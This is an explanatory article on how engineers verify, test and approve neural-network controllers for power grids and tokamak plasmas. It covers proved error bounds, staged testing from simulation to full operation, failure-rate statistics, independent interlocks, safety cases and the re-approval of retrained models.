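Demand ranges from 0.6 to 1.0 of its nominal value. The first maximum ranges from 0 to 0.3 and the second from 0 to 0.2. Treating them separately gives a highest possible voltage of 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 1.12, which is above a limit of 1.05. But both terms depend on the same demand, so they can't take the values that give 1.12 at the same time. If the software splits the demand range at 0.8, it finds that v is at most 1.04 in each half, which proves that the voltage stays within the limit. Real networks have hundreds of such terms. The software keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

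Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, included these worst-case bounds in training so the network learned to keep them small. They tested grids of 57 to 793 buses, with each load between 60 and 100 per cent of its nominal value. The table shows how far the voltage could go beyond its limit, as a fraction of the design voltage, for networks that predict the voltage at every bus.

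| Grid | Worst in 5,000 test cases, new training | Proved bound, ordinary training | Proved bound, new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.08 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

The new training greatly improved the bounds, but a bound that allows a 35 per cent violation is still useless to an operator who has to stay within 5 or 10 per cent. The true worst case lies between the test result and the bound, and more computing time might narrow the gap. The researchers could rule out line-flow violations only on the 57-bus grid.

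The proofs assume a grid with all its lines in service. An outage changes the equations that turn voltages into line flows, so a proof for the intact grid doesn't show whether the N-1 criterion is met. Engineers would need a separate proof for each outage, or a neural network that takes the grid's topology as an input. The proofs also don't cover loads above their nominal values, which could well occur when operators most need a guarantee.

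The network's predictions can also differ from the physical grid's behaviour. On the 793-bus grid, the network's predicted voltages would have matched individual loads to only 84.9 per cent on average. The real grid would settle at different voltages, which the proof doesn't cover. Giraud and colleagues also trained networks that predict only generator settings and leave the rest to conventional power-flow software. This combination meets every load exactly, and on the 118-bus grid the proof ruled out any violation of the generators' voltage limits. But the method can't analyse the conventional software's calculation, so it proves nothing about line flows.

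For now, an operator can treat the network's answer as a proposal and run the ordinary power-flow calculation on it, first for the intact grid and then for each outage (the N-1 check). This gives up much of the speed. Networks that relied on conventional software for the final step were 40 to 140 times as fast as the full optimisation, while those that predicted everything were at least 6,780 times as fast. The N-1 check would add more time.

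## Testing the system and deciding whether it may run

A proof about a neural network doesn't cover the sensors, filter, fallback and interlock around it, so engineers also have to test the complete system. Some tests can damage the machine, so a sensible programme starts with tests in which a failure would do no damage and moves on only when the results meet criteria the team set beforehand.

### Six tests in order of risk

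| Test | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation sweep | Targets and conditions in which the controller fails | Errors in the simulator itself | An unexplained failure where the team wants to use the controller |
| Fault injection | Whether the checks and fallback work when a part fails | Faults that nobody thought of | A single fault takes the system past a limit |
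| Hardware in the loop | Late commands, wrong units or signs, badly converted code | The real plasma's response | A late command that the fallback doesn't cover |
| Running without authority | Unfamiliar measurements, and commands the filter would reject | What the plasma would have done next | More rejected commands than the team predicted |
| Low-energy operation | The real plasma's response to the controller | Behaviour at high current and pressure | The interlock has to act, or errors exceed the prediction |
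| Full operation | Performance in the intended use | Rare failures | The interlock has to act more often than its designers assumed |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real control computer runs the controller, but a simulator replaces the machine. In a test without authority, often called shadow mode, the AI component reads live measurements and computes commands that are not carried out.

Before each test, the team should write down the numerical limits at which it will stop. After months of waiting for time on a tokamak, people can easily persuade themselves that an odd result doesn't matter.

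### Mapping where a controller works

Adishchev and colleagues tested their simulated EAST controller on 1,024 scenarios, spread evenly over 11 target quantities such as plasma current, density and size. The controller had to form a diverted plasma with two X-points and hold it until the end of a 1.2-second run.

| Target plasma current | Scenarios | Formed the shape | Held it for 0.5 s | Held it to the end |
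|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–250 kA | 341 | 100% | 85% | 73% |
| 250–300 kA | 341 | 98% | 84% | 74% |
| 300–350 kA | 342 | 59% | 33% | 28% |
| All | 1,024 | 86% | 67% | 58% |

The researchers count a scenario as a success if the controller formed the shape, and they describe everything below 300 kA as "reliably reachable". But in more than a quarter of the scenarios in that range, the controller failed to hold the shape to the end. An assessor would want to know why each of those runs ended early. The simulator stops a run when the plasma drifts too far from its target, which is much less serious than losing the plasma.

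The team can turn a map like this into an operating domain by choosing a standard the controller must meet. If the team required 95 per cent of runs to last to the end, no row of the table would qualify, and this version of the controller would not be allowed to run on the real machine. The researchers built it for designing pulses offline and don't propose running it on the machine.

If forming the shape were enough, the domain would depend mainly on two quantities. Adishchev and colleagues found that success is likely when

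a > 0.204 I − 37.8,

where a is the plasma's minor radius in centimetres and I is its current in kiloamperes. Every size they tested, from 24 to 36 centimetres, satisfies this rule below about 302 kA. At 320 kA the plasma needs a minor radius of at least 27.6 centimetres, and at 350 kA it needs 33.7. The controller's current error reaches about 10 kA in some conditions, which moves the boundary by 2 centimetres, so the permitted region should stop at least that far inside it. Software can then refuse any target outside the region before the pulse starts.

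The researchers believe that many of the failed high-current targets cannot be reached without external heating. The domain should exclude those targets whether the controller or the machine causes the failures, but the cause matters to anyone hoping to enlarge the domain by retraining the controller.

The sweep also leaves gaps. Every run started from the same small plasma and reached its targets after 0.6 seconds, so the map doesn't cover other starting conditions or faster changes. Even testing just a high and a low value of 11 quantities, in every combination, would take 2,048 runs, twice as many as the researchers made. The sweep can show the effect of current and size clearly, but it could miss a small region of failures that depends on several quantities at once. Because the team would draw the boundary around the runs that went well, it should check the chosen region with new runs.

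### Faults, delays and converted code

In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for DIII-D to cope with missing sensors. At the start of each simulated run, they switched off each of 114 magnetic sensors with a probability of 30 per cent. They then tested the controller on 120 plasma shapes with 33 sensors off, the same ones that were out of action on the real machine.

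The average shape error was 4.1 centimetres, compared with 3.4 for a controller trained for exactly that set of missing sensors. A controller trained with only 10 per cent of the sensors off averaged 5.4 centimetres. Another, trained with half of them off, had a slightly lower average error of 3.9 centimetres, but it lost the diverted configuration altogether on some shapes. A team that accepted controllers on their average error would still have chosen it.

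These tests cover only sensors that stayed off for the whole run. The software replaced each missing reading with an average value. A sensor that fails halfway through a pulse, or gives a wrong but plausible reading, could have a quite different effect. Sorokin and colleagues leave failures during a pulse to future work.

*State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* tested its current and position controller in a simulation with added noise and a 2-millisecond delay. The simulated plasma stayed within safe limits, with moderate vertical oscillations. However, the same simulator had reproduced the vertical position in a real pulse with only limited accuracy, so the simulated oscillations may be the wrong size.

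Researchers usually convert a trained network into faster code before they install it, and the conversion can introduce errors. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* describes translating the DIII-D rotation controller's network into C. On EXL-50U, a converted network took 0.056 milliseconds on average but 0.413 in the slowest case. Engineers should compare the slowest time with the deadline, which is 1 millisecond on that machine. That millisecond must also cover reading the sensors, estimating the plasma's position and sending the commands, so a hardware-in-the-loop test should time the whole cycle.

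Sorokin and colleagues tested their DIII-D controller in a second, independent simulator, GSevolve, which connects directly to the machine's plasma control system. They had trained the controller to act 1,000 times a second but ran it at 4,000. That mismatch could easily have caused problems, but they saw no loss of performance.

### Shadow mode and its blind spot

Shadow mode exposes the AI component to real noise, sensor drift and unusual events at no risk to the plasma. It can show how often the safety filter would have intervened and whether the detector for unfamiliar conditions raises too many alarms. But the live controller's commands determine what the sensors read next. If the AI component's voltage commands are slightly too low on every cycle, the live controller still keeps the plasma on target, so the test doesn't reveal the drift those errors could cause.

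Comparing the two sets of commands doesn't solve this. On EXL-50U, the learned controller kept the voltage on the central solenoid almost constant, while the conventional one made large, rapid adjustments. Both held the plasma, so a command that differs from the live controller's isn't necessarily wrong. The DIII-D and EXL-50U papers don't report a shadow stage. Skipping it is defensible on machines where a failed pulse does little harm, but harder to defend on ITER.

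Shadow mode is more informative for power grids than for fusion, because engineers can calculate the effect of each switching action the AI component proposes. Grid engineers also need it more, because a grid that serves customers has no harmless low-energy setting. The nearest equivalent is to limit the component's authority, for example to one substation and to actions that operators can quickly reverse.

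### From simulator to machine on DIII-D

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) let a learned controller take over DIII-D's shaping coils near the end of pulses that other scientists had already used. This timing kept the controller from spoiling their experiments and limited its time in control. In the first test, the machine's conventional fast loop for vertical position stayed on. In the next pulse, the researchers extended the learned controller's time from 0.5 to 3 seconds, longer than any of its training runs. They also switched off the fast loop partway through, which did not make control worse.

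The plasma didn't behave quite as it had in simulation. It had more heating than the reference pulse, and its outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. The controller kept the total coil current 15 per cent lower than in the reference case, and the plasma expanded. With these early controllers, the errors in shape and position grew as the pressure rose, so a low-energy test would have given little warning of them.

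The researchers then changed how the simulator handled pressure and trained new controllers. These showed no visible response to changes in beam heating, and their average shape error was below 1.2 centimetres in most cases. The height of the X-point was still typically wrong by about 4 centimetres, ten times the horizontal error. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this to the current near the plasma's edge, which their training did not control.

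These errors come from the last 100 milliseconds of control in each of 11 pulses, a window chosen to leave out temporary effects. That is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but a safety assessment also needs to include those effects, because the plasma may come closest to the wall just after a takeover.

The later controller by Sorokin and colleagues shows how errors can grow on the way to the machine. These are its average errors in X-point position:

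| Test | Training simulator | Independent simulator | DIII-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse 205576 | 1.03 cm | 2.76 cm | 6.91 cm |
| Pulse 205580, first target | 1.47 cm | 2.50 cm | 2.80 cm |
| Pulse 205580, second target | 2.08 cm | 2.63 cm | 4.15 cm |

In all three tests, the error increased at each stage, but the average error of the whole shape was smaller on DIII-D than in the independent simulator. A team that watched only the average would have missed the problem. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the raw magnetic readings may have a constant offset, which the conventional shape reconstruction already corrects for, and they note that both pulses kept the intended configuration. Even so, an error two and a half times the independent simulator's prediction, with only a possible explanation, is a good reason to stop before raising the plasma's energy.

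The AI component had a narrow task in all these experiments. Zolotarev, speaking for the developer, said the DIII-D experiment was "only about controlling the small poloidal coil system", according to Nuclear Engineering International. The experiment therefore can't show how the controller would work alongside learned control of heating or fuel.

### Two transfers on EXL-50U

The learned controller for plasma current and position on EXL-50U took control 300 milliseconds into the pulse, after a 10-millisecond transition from the conventional controller, and ran for 650 milliseconds. The conventional fast loop controlled the vertical position throughout. The learned controller's average error in plasma current was just under 6 kA, about the same as the conventional controller's in a similar pulse. Its largest error was 32 kA, compared with 19 kA for the conventional one, and the largest error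 matters more than the average for staying within a limit.

The developers trained this controller on plasmas that touch the wall. It couldn't fully sustain diverted plasmas, because the model used to train it leaves out changes in plasma shape. Diverted plasmas are therefore outside its operating domain, even though the machine can produce them and the software would accept the same targets.

Xing and colleagues gave a different learned controller the more dangerous job of controlling the plasma's vertical position. It acted only within a fixed time window, and the standard controller ran before and after. In one pulse the window lasted 200 milliseconds. For the first half, the plasma current was near its steady level and the plasma stayed close to its target. The current then began to fall, the plasma drifted from its target, and its oscillations grew.

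The comparison with the conventional controller uses only the steady 100 milliseconds after each takeover. It supports the claim that the learned controller works at a steady current. The result from the second half of the window is just as useful to an assessor because it shows one limit of the operating domain. Until someone improves the learned controller, it should hand over control before the current starts to fall.

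### How much a clean record proves

If a controller fails in a fraction p of pulses, the probability that n independent pulses all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set this probability equal to 0.05 and solve for p to find the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, after n pulses without a failure. The limit is about 3/n.

| Record | Failure rate could still be as high as |
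|---|---|
| 11 pulses, no failures | 24% |
| 100 pulses, no failures | 3% |
| 1,000 pulses, no failures | 0.3% |
| 1,000 pulses, one failure | 0.47% |
| 10,000 pulses, no failures | 0.03% |

The top row is the number of pulses in the DIII-D statistics. Even if none of them counts as a failure, there are too few to rule out a failure rate of almost one in four.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. Showing that a controller has fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the upper end of the SIL 3 band, would take about 30 million hours without one. That is more than 3,400 years, or about 216 million ITER pulses of 500 seconds each.

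These figures also assume that the pulses are independent, but tokamak pulses often aren't. A network with fixed weights gives nearly the same commands when it gets nearly the same measurements, so repeating a successful pulse adds little evidence. If failures depend entirely on conditions that stay the same throughout a session, such as the state of the wall, then 1,000 clean pulses run in 50 sessions count as only 50 independent trials. The bound on the failure rate is then about 6 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

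Simulated runs take much less time. Sorokin and colleagues can test a controller on 120 shapes in 10 to 15 minutes. At that speed, 3,000 runs would take four to six hours, and completing them without a failure would bound the failure rate at 0.1 per cent. But this bound applies only to the simulator, under the conditions the team chose. More runs would not have revealed the 6.9-centimetre error on DIII-D, which neither simulator reproduced.

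### Why the case has to rest on independent protection

Tests alone can't establish a very low failure rate, but a separate interlock can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose tests have shown that a controller needs the interlock in at most 0.3 per cent of pulses, and the interlock fails on one demand in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the machine goes unprotected in at most three pulses per million. At 2,000 pulses a year, that is at most about once in 170 years.

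Engineers can support the figure for the interlock in ways they can't for a neural network. They can check its simple logic and the known failure rates of its parts. Between pulses, when no plasma is at risk, they can also feed it false signals and count how often it responds.

The calculation depends heavily on the controller and the interlock failing independently. Suppose that 5 per cent of the controller's failures come from a bad sensor that also keeps the interlock from detecting the problem. The machine then goes unprotected about 150 times per million pulses, or about once every three years. The shared sensor makes this about 50 times more frequent, although the interlock is as reliable as before. Finding such shared causes will often improve safety more than running another thousand test pulses.

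Testing the controller still matters, because the tests show how often it will trigger the interlock, and each trigger can stress the machine. Some failures, such as runaway electrons in ITER's most powerful plasmas, also have no dependable last defence. The team then has to keep the plasma's energy low enough for the machine to survive a failure until the team has better evidence.

### What a safety case should contain

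A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It breaks the overall claim into smaller ones that an assessor can check. For a learned plasma controller, the main claims might be these:

| Claim | Evidence | Question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| The controller works throughout its operating domain | Simulation sweeps and staged pulses | Did fresh runs confirm the boundary, and which pulses did you leave out? |
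| Every command stays within its limits | Filter tests with deliberate faults | What does the filter do when no permitted command exists? |
| The fallback can take over | Forced handovers during pulses | How far off target was the plasma when it took over? |
| The interlock protects the machine from any command | Hazard analysis and regular tests | Which sensors, power supplies and settings does it share with the controller? |

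The case should name the exact version of the network and the configuration of the machine. It should also list the events that would invalidate it, such as an unexplained interlock action.

On EXL-50U, the operators choose between conventional and learned control before the pulse, and the choice stays fixed during the pulse's main phase. The learned controller sends its commands directly to the power supplies. An assessor would therefore ask what would switch the system to the conventional fallback mid-pulse, and whether anyone has tried making that switch.

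Assessors should try to prove a safety case wrong. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades. A team whose controller has just had a successful campaign may make the same mistake, so assessors should not depend on that team for funding or promotion.

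Published papers are a poor substitute for an incident record. The DIII-D and EXL-50U papers don't report any damage to the machines, but their purpose is to demonstrate a method. Xing and colleagues, for instance, compare seven pulses out of more than ten. Some failures appear in the literature, such as the disruption at Seo and colleagues' most cautious setting and the TCV shutdown in which Wang and colleagues' plasma moved into the wall. An operator's safety case should list every pulse in which a learned controller had authority, including those in which the filter, fallback or interlock had to act.

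### Approving a retrained model

A tokamak changes with use, so leaving a model unchanged also carries a risk. Kishan Rajput of Jefferson Lab found that data from DIII-D's main field coils drift from pulse to pulse, and he expects that a model trained only on past data would probably be unreliable (American Nuclear Society, *New ML framework predicts shifts between shots at DIII-D*).

DIII-D's researchers can already replace a model within about a week. Egemen Kolemen of Princeton told Nuclear News (*PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models*, 2026) that users of PACMAN can swap an algorithm "without touching the rest of the system". The other code stays the same, but the new model can still change how the rest of the system behaves. If a retrained tearing-mode predictor gives slightly higher probabilities, they will cross the unchanged 10 per cent threshold more often,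 and the system will redirect the microwaves more often.

The tests to repeat depend on what has changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A limit in the filter | Filter tests, and the gap between the filter's limit and the interlock's |
| New weights, with the same inputs and outputs | Full simulation sweep, fault injection, timing, a period in shadow mode and some low-energy pulses |
| A new or replaced sensor | All of the tests for new weights, plus the input checks and the search for shared causes of failure |
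| New equipment under the model's control | Everything, starting with the hazard analysis |

A change to the machine can also require a new model. The wiring that connects DIII-D's coils to their power supplies can vary from pulse to pulse, and each controller from Subbotin and colleagues works with only one arrangement. The control system should check the wiring before it lets the controller act.

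Comparing average scores is not enough to approve new weights. When Sorokin and colleagues removed one part of their training method, the average reward stayed the same, but many more runs ended early. It is better to compare the old and new versions scenario by scenario. For example, if a new EAST controller held the plasma to the end in 600 of 1,000 scenarios, up from 580, it might have fixed 120 failures and introduced 100 new ones. Operators would need to know about the new failures, because they might have been relying on the controller in those scenarios.

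The simulated tests fit easily into a week. Sorokin and colleagues' controller takes about a day to train, and a sweep takes minutes or hours. Time on the machine is scarcer, and every new version starts with no record of its own. If a team runs 100 pulses a week and replaces the model every week, it cannot show that any version's failure rate is below about 3 per cent. Evidence from earlier versions helps only if the team can argue that the new one behaves similarly.

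The existing record for the filter and interlock can remain valid if the team leaves them unchanged. The team and its assessor can also agree in advance on a plan that lists which changes need only the standard tests. US medical device regulators already accept such plans for machine-learning software. A plan for a plasma controller might allow new weights trained on recent pulses, as long as the inputs, outputs and operating domain stay the same.

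Models that learn continuously don't fit this scheme. Rajput's team has developed one that adapts as data arrive, to help researchers predict faults. This may be acceptable for a tool that only warns people. But if a model that controls the plasma kept learning, it would no longer be the version that passed the tests, so operators should freeze its weights during pulses, test each update as a new version and keep the previous version ready to reinstall.
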